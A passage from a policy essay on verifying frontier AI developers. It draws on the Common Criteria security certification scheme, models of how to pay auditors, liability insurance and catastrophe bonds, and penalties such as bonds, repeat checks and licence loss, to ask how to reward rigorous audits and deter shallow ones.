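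Demanding buyers probably explain much of this. The Portal's list from June 2024 includes passports and smart-card chips at EAL4 to EAL6, while most of the databases on it are at EAL2. Governments that issue passports have strong reasons to want a secure chip, and a separate European agreement recognised high levels for smart cards. So despite equal recognition under one agreement, rigorous work still had a market where customers or other rules rewarded it, as with C's most cautious customers. The 2019 figures can't show how many other vendors would have sought higher levels if the 2014 agreement had rewarded them for it.

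### Did higher levels mean safer products?

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, matched Common Criteria certificates to a public database of security flaws. They left out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws there. The correlation between a product's assurance level and its number of known flaws was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with the average severity of those flaws was −0.28, so flaws in products at higher levels tended to be less severe. This is encouraging, but different kinds of product get different levels, so deeper evaluation may not be the cause.

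Some products with high assurance ratings also had serious faults. ROCA, a flaw in how some chips generated encryption keys, could let an attacker work out a user's private key. It affected certified smart cards, including Estonia's national identity cards. A high assurance level made evaluators more likely to find a serious fault, but did not guarantee that they would.

A vendor could also earn a high assurance level by narrowing what was evaluated. In *SoK*, Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at an American laboratory, explains that a certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, within a boundary that the vendor draws. The vendor can leave out the product's most popular features, or assume that some other system will handle passwords. GAO reported that vendors could remove a feature from the evaluation after the laboratory found a flaw in it. Janovsky and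 colleagues note that when Microsoft Windows received an EAL4 certificate in the early 2000s, the evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile.

An AI developer could game this credit by buying a deep audit of a claim that matters little for safety. For example, a company might have excellent evidence that its chatbot refuses rude requests but almost none about how well it can hack. The regulator should set the claims that an audit must cover before giving any credit for depth, and the certificate should show both the claims covered and the depth of the audit.

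Even basic evaluations did some good. Officials told GAO that nearly all evaluated products had software flaws, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the American scheme had never measured its effectiveness, partly because confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors made the findings hard to collect. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by requiring auditors to report anonymous totals of what they find, which would show whether deeper levels of assurance deserve extra legal credit.

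From about 2013, the United States scheme dropped assurance levels and required every product of a given type to meet the same profile, "no more and no less", in Patel's words. This made products easier to compare, but vendors got no credit for doing more. The evaluation laboratory atsec, in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), objected to similar plans for international profiles because an evaluation that becomes a checklist "has no value at all". That is an overstatement, since a good checklist can catch common mistakes. Atsec also had a commercial interest, because laboratories sell the expert judgment that a checklist replaces. The objection is stronger for frontier AI, where auditors don't yet know which dangerous behaviours to put on the list.

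Europe kept graded labels, which let buyers see how a product was assessed, but a higher grade doesn't always bring more legal credit. According to *Common Criteria in 2026*, by the testing company QIMA, certificates at the "substantial" and "high" levels of the EU's version of Common Criteria bring the same presumption that a product complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

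### Inflation, small developers and levels nobody can reach

Giving more legal credit for deeper audits also makes it more profitable to exaggerate their depth. If AAL-2 brings $2.5 million more credit than AAL-1, an auditor could do AAL-1 work, call it AAL-2 and share the gain with its client. In Opp and colleagues' model of rating agencies, the agencies stop investigating entirely when the bonus for top grades is large enough.

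The regulator can make this harder by basing each level on facts it can check, such as how long the auditors spent, which models they could query and whether another team got the same test results. It would still need to examine some of the audit work, because an auditor could spend 2,000 hours with full access and learn very little. A modest premium also reduces the gain from cheating, which is another reason not to offer whatever it takes to win over A.

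Small developers could lose out. Critics of the Common Criteria complained that it put vendors with few resources at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose the basic credit is worth only $3 million to developer E, a small business, and rigorous assurance would bring it $0.5 million in other benefits. At the prices in the example, weak assurance leaves E $2.5 million better off. Rigorous assurance leaves it $1 million worse off without a premium, and only $1.5 million better off with a premium of $2.5 million. E would therefore keep its weak assurance, but it might lose customers to rivals with a better label.

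That may be acceptable if E makes a low-risk product. If E builds a dangerous model, E's size is not a good reason to accept weak evidence, although the government could pay for part of the audit.

If a law offered credit for the highest assurance levels, such as AAL-3, before anyone could reliably deliver them, developers would want the label and some auditors would grant it without providing the assurance it stands for. It would be safer to pay for trials first, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and add the credit once independent teams have shown they can deliver these levels.

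### A high minimum for everyone

A simpler rule would make every developer buy rigorous assurance. In the example, this would get deep investigations from A, B and C without a premium. A would end up with $6 million instead of $9.5 million, so it would still seek approval. The regulator wouldn't need to guess what each developer wants, and auditors would have to guard only one level against inflation.

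DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz's model lends some support to giving more legal credit for deeper assurance. In the model, sellers choose their own tests, and a planner can raise the certification standard to give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on testing.

However, a high minimum holds A's modest model to the same standard as C's powerful one, and drives E out of the market. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* similarly concludes that a minimum standard for workers lowers overall welfare by reducing the supply of skill, whereas disclosure raises welfare. But that conclusion covers only welfare within the profession's own market. If E's model could help someone cause a disaster, keeping it off the market until E has better evidence might be worth far more than the lost sales.

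A minimum assurance level that rises with risk avoids most of these problems. Brundage and colleagues' recommendation of a higher level for the most advanced developers could become such a rule. Developer C would have to meet the higher level, while Developer A could qualify with the lower one. Extra credit would then matter only for work above each developer's minimum, where a mistake about how much to give would be tolerable.

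For frontier developers, this is probably better than relying on a premium alone. There are few of them, they can afford deep audits, and much of the harm from a bad model could fall on people who are not their customers. Graded credit makes more sense for the far more numerous companies that build ordinary products on frontier models, because the value of a deep audit varies widely among them.

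## Making assurers and insurers pay for their mistakes

An auditor that sells a shallow audit as a thorough one keeps the money it saved. A regulator can try to detect the misrepresentation, but it can also make the auditor lose money when a model it passed turns out to have a serious fault. This gives the auditor a financial reason to audit thoroughly, even if the client would rather it didn't.

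The loss from a mistake has to be large to give an auditor a financial reason to do rigorous work. Suppose an auditor earns the same fee either way, and a rigorous audit costs it $4 million more than a weak one. If one model in ten has a serious fault, an auditor that finds 20% of faults wrongly passes 8 models in every 100 it audits, while one that finds 90% wrongly passes 1. Rigour therefore prevents 7 mistakes per 100 audits, and pays for itself only if each mistake costs the auditor more than $4 million ÷ 0.07, or about $57 million. If only one mistake in ten is discovered, the penalty for each discovered mistake has to exceed about $570 million, which is probably more than a specialist audit firm is worth.

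Proposals for penalising mistakes differ in who pays, how soon, and what counts as proof.

| Arrangement | Who loses money | When | Evidence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment withdrawn after a miss | Auditor | When the government discovers the miss | The government's own monitoring |
| Liability insurance | Insurer | When the developer has to compensate someone | A successful claim |
| Bond | Auditor, from money deposited in advance | When an agreed event happens | An incident or a failed retest |
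| Repeat checks | Auditor | Within weeks | A gap between two sets of results |
| Loss of licence | Auditor, through lost future income | After an investigation | Serious or repeated poor work |

### How to pay a private regulator

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how a government should pay the private regulators in Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets if it can't tell good ones from bad ones. They call these regulators auditors in the published version (Bova et al., 2024).

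In the model, each auditor first chooses high or low quality. A high-quality auditor has a 60% chance of exposing an unsafe company, and a low-quality one has no chance. Companies will pay less than high quality costs, so a high-quality auditor loses 1 unit per company while a low-quality one breaks even. Without government money, auditors therefore choose low quality.

Companies see what kind of auditor they face and then decide whether to develop AI safely. They race in pairs for a large prize. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. A company that the auditor catches skipping safety work must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

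With a low-quality auditor, two safe companies earn 49 units each and two unsafe ones earn 30. But a safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and ends up with −1, so companies tend to skip the safety work. With a high-quality auditor, a safe company earns 39 against an unsafe rival but would earn only about 25 if it skipped the safety work too, so companies learn to be safe.

The government can pay auditors in three ways. The table shows what an auditor earns per company from a payment of 1.2 units, with the high-quality auditor's result first.

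| Payment | Companies always safe | Companies always unsafe | Companies adapt to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment to every auditor | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 / 0 | −0.28 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.57 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

A flat payment leaves the low-quality auditor 1 unit ahead, however large the payment is. Giving developers equal credit for weak and rigorous evidence has the same defect.

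Bova et al. find that spending more on bounties for catching unsafe companies doesn't help, and that companies behave much as they would without auditors. A bounty does have the advantage that only a high-quality auditor can earn one. But a bounty of 1.2 units is too small, since a 60% chance of earning it is worth 0.72 and high quality costs 1. A bounty of 2 would give the high-quality auditor a profit of 0.2 as long as companies stayed unsafe. However, companies respond to the better auditor by becoming safe, so it earns no bounties and again loses 1 unit per company. It then cuts its quality, and the companies go back to skipping safety work. An auditor who foresees this never invests in quality.

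A regulator could accidentally create this problem, for example by ranking auditors on how many violations they find. Auditors might also exaggerate small faults to earn a bounty. Software companies' "bug bounties" for outside researchers are different because the company itself offers the reward and usually has to pay for a repair rather than face a punishment.

Bova et al. recommend "vigilant" incentives, in which the government pays every auditor, then takes the money back from any auditor that missed unsafe behaviour. When companies adapt to their auditor, a high-quality auditor deters its clients from unsafe behaviour, so it has nothing to miss and keeps its payment even if it catches nobody. A low-quality auditor loses the payment because its clients are unsafe and it catches none of them. High-quality auditing is therefore more profitable if the payment exceeds its extra cost of 1.

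### What vigilant payment needs to work

Bova et al. simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. With vigilant payment, many but not all auditors chose high quality. Once companies routinely behaved safely, low-quality auditors also kept their payment and earned more than careful ones, so some auditors became lax and unsafe behaviour returned. Paying 20% of the money as bounties destabilised the system, while paying 10% weakened it only slightly.

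The simulation is less encouraging for frontier AI. Vigilant payment reduced unsafe behaviour less with ten companies than with fifty, and the United States has fewer than ten leading frontier developers. The assumed risk of disaster is also very high. If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the paper's formulas imply that companies skip it against society's interest only when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, the extra speed is worth the risk in the model. However, that calculation counts only the companies' own gains and losses. When Bova et al. added large harms to outsiders, auditing became worthwhile in many more cases.

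The most demanding assumption is that the government discovers every miss. If it discovered only half of them, a low-quality auditor would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 units to make high quality worthwhile. If it discovered one in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10 units. Bova et al. accept that vigilant payment depends on a government that can monitor AI companies itself.

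A government could be slower and less expert than the auditors and still catch some of their mistakes, because finding a past mistake is easier than judging a new model before release. By the time the government looks back, there may have been an accident, a whistleblower may have come forward, or researchers may have better tests. The government doesn't have to be able to spot every unsafe company, and if it could, it would hardly need auditors. But it would have little to go on if an unsafe company had simply been lucky.

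Bova et al. also tested a penalty for auditors whose clients cause a disaster. A large enough penalty eliminated low-quality auditing except where the risk was very low. But even a high-quality auditor misses 40% of unsafe companies in the model, and it may refuse the work if it expects heavy fines for honest mistakes.

### Making an insurer the verifier

*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes using an insurer's money instead of the government's. Under most plans for IVOs, developers would choose and pay their verifier. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the verifying. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, but wouldn't have to judge whether any model was safe.

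An insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay for the damage, whereas an IVO that does so mainly risks its reputation and its licence. The insurer could hire the same experts, or pay an independent evaluator, who would be working for a client that wants an accurate assessment. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole developer, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment would cause fires.

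In principle, a developer with weak evidence pays a higher premium. Suppose a developer must carry $500 million of cover. If its model has a serious fault, the chance of a claim for the full amount within the year is 20%. To cover expenses and profit, the insurer charges 25% more than its expected claims.

| Evidence the developer provides | Chance of a serious fault | Expected claims | Annual premium |
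|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| A clean weak audit | 8% | $8 million | $10 million |
| A clean rigorous audit | 1% | $1 million | $1.25 million |

The rigorous audit costs $4 million more than the weak one but saves $8.75 million in insurance premiums. That would be enough to make developers A, B and C from the earlier example all choose the rigorous audit, and no regulator would have to guess how much to reward rigour.

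With $100 million of cover, the saving falls to $1.75 million. That looks like enough for C, which needed only $1 million of extra credit to choose rigour, but not for A or B. However, $2 million of C's gain from rigorous work comes from finding faults early, and C has less reason to look for faults if an insurer will pay for the accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the whole $2 million disappeared, C would need a saving of $3 million and would also choose the weak audit. Making the developer pay the first part of every claim would preserve some of its motive to be careful.

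The example also works only if the insurer can tell a rigorous audit from a weak one. An insurer is more likely to manage this than most customers, because it can demand access before it agrees to cover a developer. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that AI premiums will probably depend heavily on things that are easy to verify, such as a company's size and sector. A large careful developer would then pay as much as a large careless one. Insurers could still refuse cover to developers that lack specific protections, as cyber insurers do with companies that don't use multi-factor authentication.

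*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, defends IVOs against Weil. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, sponsored the report. CSIS argues that IVOs would need a public licence, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they verify. These rules are useful, but a verifier with no shares in a client can still fear losing its fees. CSIS is more persuasive when it argues that IVOs and insurance can work together, since an insurer that relies on an IVO's report still has its own money at stake.

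### What insurers sell now

According to CSIS, more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI losses from their policies, and state commissioners approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so even a company with good audits could lose its cover because someone alleged that AI was involved.

Older insurance policies often neither include nor exclude AI. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes describes an industry study that found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) may be in conventional policies that weren't designed for them. Insurers that haven't noticed these risks can't charge less to customers who manage them well.

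A small specialist market links cover to evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and sells insurance of up to $50 million per customer. CSIS reports that customers must be certified to get the insurance, and that outside evaluators test their agents every quarter. One of AIUC's founders was previously chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025). The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

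AIUC-1 could complement a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. A SOC 2 report can show that a company controls who has access to its customer records, while tests of an AI agent can show whether a stranger can persuade it to reveal them. The financial incentives also differ. An accounting firm that writes a careless SOC 2 report may lose its reputation or a lawsuit, but it doesn't automatically pay when a client has a breach, whereas an insurer that relies on a careless AIUC-1 test may have to pay the client's claim.

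That incentive depends on whose money pays the claims. Armilla, another specialist, is a managing general agent, meaning it sells policies backed by other insurers' capital. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that Armilla's cover requires continuing assessments of the customer's model. If those assessments were too lenient, the insurers behind Armilla would bear most of the losses, so they would have to check its work or make it share them.

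The German reinsurer Munich Re has a simpler arrangement. It agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays out if the model misses it. Both sides can measure the result, and an insurer with many such policies soon learns whether its assessments were any good.

None of these products comes close to covering a frontier developer's largest risks. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

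### When the premium is a poor guide to risk

An insurer can't calculate a fair discount for rigorous evidence without knowing how often models fail after good and bad audits. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the organisers found that most answers rested on opinions instead of data. The amounts at stake over false AI output have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a bad answer by an airline's chatbot, to $110 million, in a defamation claim against Google. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses, by charging more when they were unsure. This shows that insurers can price an uncertain risk, but not that they can price a weak audit differently from a strong one. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance, because insurers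 first need better assurance themselves.

Catastrophes are a harder problem because an insurer can't lose more than it has. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion is an expected loss of $100 million. An insurer with $2 billion of capital can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $200,000, or 0.2% of the true figure. It would have little reason to pay to investigate that risk deeply. Weil accepts this, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Weil also argues that measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment and security, reduce the chance of a catastrophe too. That is plausible for an AI agent that escapes its test environment, but less so for a model that gives dangerous biological advice, because such advice may never have led to a smaller claim.

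Insurers also normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect claims of about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $200 million. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and the claims would come from the same fault, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a single AI provider's mistake that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

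Competition can also lead insurers to ask for less evidence. In the premium example, a developer with a rigorous audit pays $4.5 million for the audit and $1.25 million for insurance, a total of $5.75 million. A rival insurer could offer to cover the developer for $4 million without any audit. That price is far below the $10 million in claims the rival should expect, but there is a 98% chance that it will pay no claims in the first year and about a 90% chance that it will pay none in the first five. Its managers could earn bonuses and leave before the loss arrived. Trout reports that insurers entering a new market sometimes underprice to gain customers and collect data. CSIS cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on improving their customers' security.

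An insurer can understand a risk and still welcome lenient evidence if it lowers a regulatory cost, as life insurers did when they bought bonds with flattering private ratings. An AI insurer also pays only for successful claims, not for all the harm a developer causes. It can reduce those claims by preventing accidents or by helping its client win in court, and Trout cites evidence that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Clear rules that make developers liable regardless of fault would make it harder for insurers to reduce claims through legal defense.

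### A narrow mandate for catastrophic risks

Trout has reviewed evidence from other industries and thinks insurers can reduce harm if the market has the right structure. Cover for rare, severe pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to have made companies more careful, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made them less careful. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. It has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so a plant can't escape a strict inspection by switching to a competitor.

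Trout warns against a broad insurance requirement with limits of around $100 million, because insurers would probably compete to sell that cover cheaply. Trout would instead require only the most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurer that a developer owns and uses only to insure itself. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could make existing insurers cover them jointly. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from compulsory insurance, though it did not fund the research.

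A single insurer also has more reason to pay for safety research. Trout illustrates this in a post for LawAI with fireproofing, which protects the neighbours' houses as well as the owner's, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection. But a mutual owned by a few frontier developers could agree to be lenient with them, especially about harms too large for it to pay for. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial-strength rating, which should discourage it from underpricing, but the history of credit ratings is a reason not to rely on that requirement alone.

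### Matching the penalty to the failure

Tech Policy Press describes small assessors as financially dependent on their clients. A central payment pool would reduce that dependence. Random assignment would stop developers choosing the most lenient auditor, though with only two qualified firms, a developer would still have an even chance of getting the more lenient one. Neither measure would make an auditor work harder, because a lazy auditor would still get paid and assigned work. A trial by Gujarat's pollution regulator combined both measures with repeat checks, and later with extra pay for accuracy.

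Repeat checks have a big advantage where disasters are rare, because they can catch poor work on a model that happens to be safe. Suppose a regulator rechecks one audit in five and has an 80% chance of recognising shallow work in those it rechecks. A lazy auditor would then have a 16% chance of being caught, so a penalty of just over $25 million would outweigh the $4 million it saved. The penalty for a missed fault had to be at least $57 million, and far more if most faults never came to light. With only a handful of frontier audits a year, a regulator could recheck them all, and a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough.

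The regulator would need its own experts and access to the same version of the model. It could rerun tests, look at the auditor's working records, or send auditors a model with a planted fault and see who found it. The faults would have to vary so that auditors could not prepare for just one kind.

Losing a licence is a suitable penalty for auditors who repeatedly fail such checks. It costs a firm its future profits, so a firm that expects to earn $2 million a year for ten years has at most $20 million to lose. That would deter shallow work if the regulator rechecked every audit, but not if it rechecked audits only after a disaster. The regulator must also be willing to revoke a licence, which may be difficult if doing so would leave only one firm to audit the whole industry.

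A bond ensures that an auditor has money to pay for its mistakes. An auditor could deposit $60 million for five years and lose it if someone discovered a serious fault that the audit should have found. Few specialist firms have that much, so most would need a backer, who would want to examine the quality of their audits first. However, large bonds could exclude small firms with the best technical skills, and the auditor would lose nothing if a fault were discovered in the sixth year.

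AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a related idea, a catastrophe bond issued by the developer. Investors put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined AI disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money. They would presumably demand higher payments from a developer with weak safety evidence, which would reward rigour much as insurance premiums do. Because investors pay up front, the money can't disappear when an insurer goes bankrupt. But investors can't lose more than they put in, so, like insurers, they would have reason to ignore the difference between a very large disaster and an even larger one.

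Developers could share losses above what any one insurer can pay. In the United States, every nuclear reactor operator contributes after a serious accident at any reactor. CSIS describes an AI version in which private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would cover tens of billions more, and the government would cover losses beyond that. Each developer would then have a financial reason to object if a rival hired a careless auditor.

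For disasters that nobody could insure, Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory fee that developers would pay for each large training run. Developers would pay it whether or not a disaster happened, so it would affect them even if the damage from a disaster would bankrupt everyone involved. But Trout recommended basing the fee on computing power, so developers with weak evidence would pay the same as developers with rigorous evidence for the same amount of computing, unless the government added a discount for more rigorous work.

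Insurance and performance guarantees suit failures that are frequent and easy to observe, such as a chatbot's false answers or an agent's mistaken payments. An insurer can learn from hundreds of claims which audits predict them, and charge customers with good audits lower premiums. Withdrawing an auditor's payment can also work for these failures, because those the auditor missed soon become apparent. For a rare catastrophe, repeat checks backed by fines or the loss of a licence are more promising, because they penalise shallow work before anything has gone wrong. Insurance with high limits can add to that pressure, but only up to the amount the insurer can pay.
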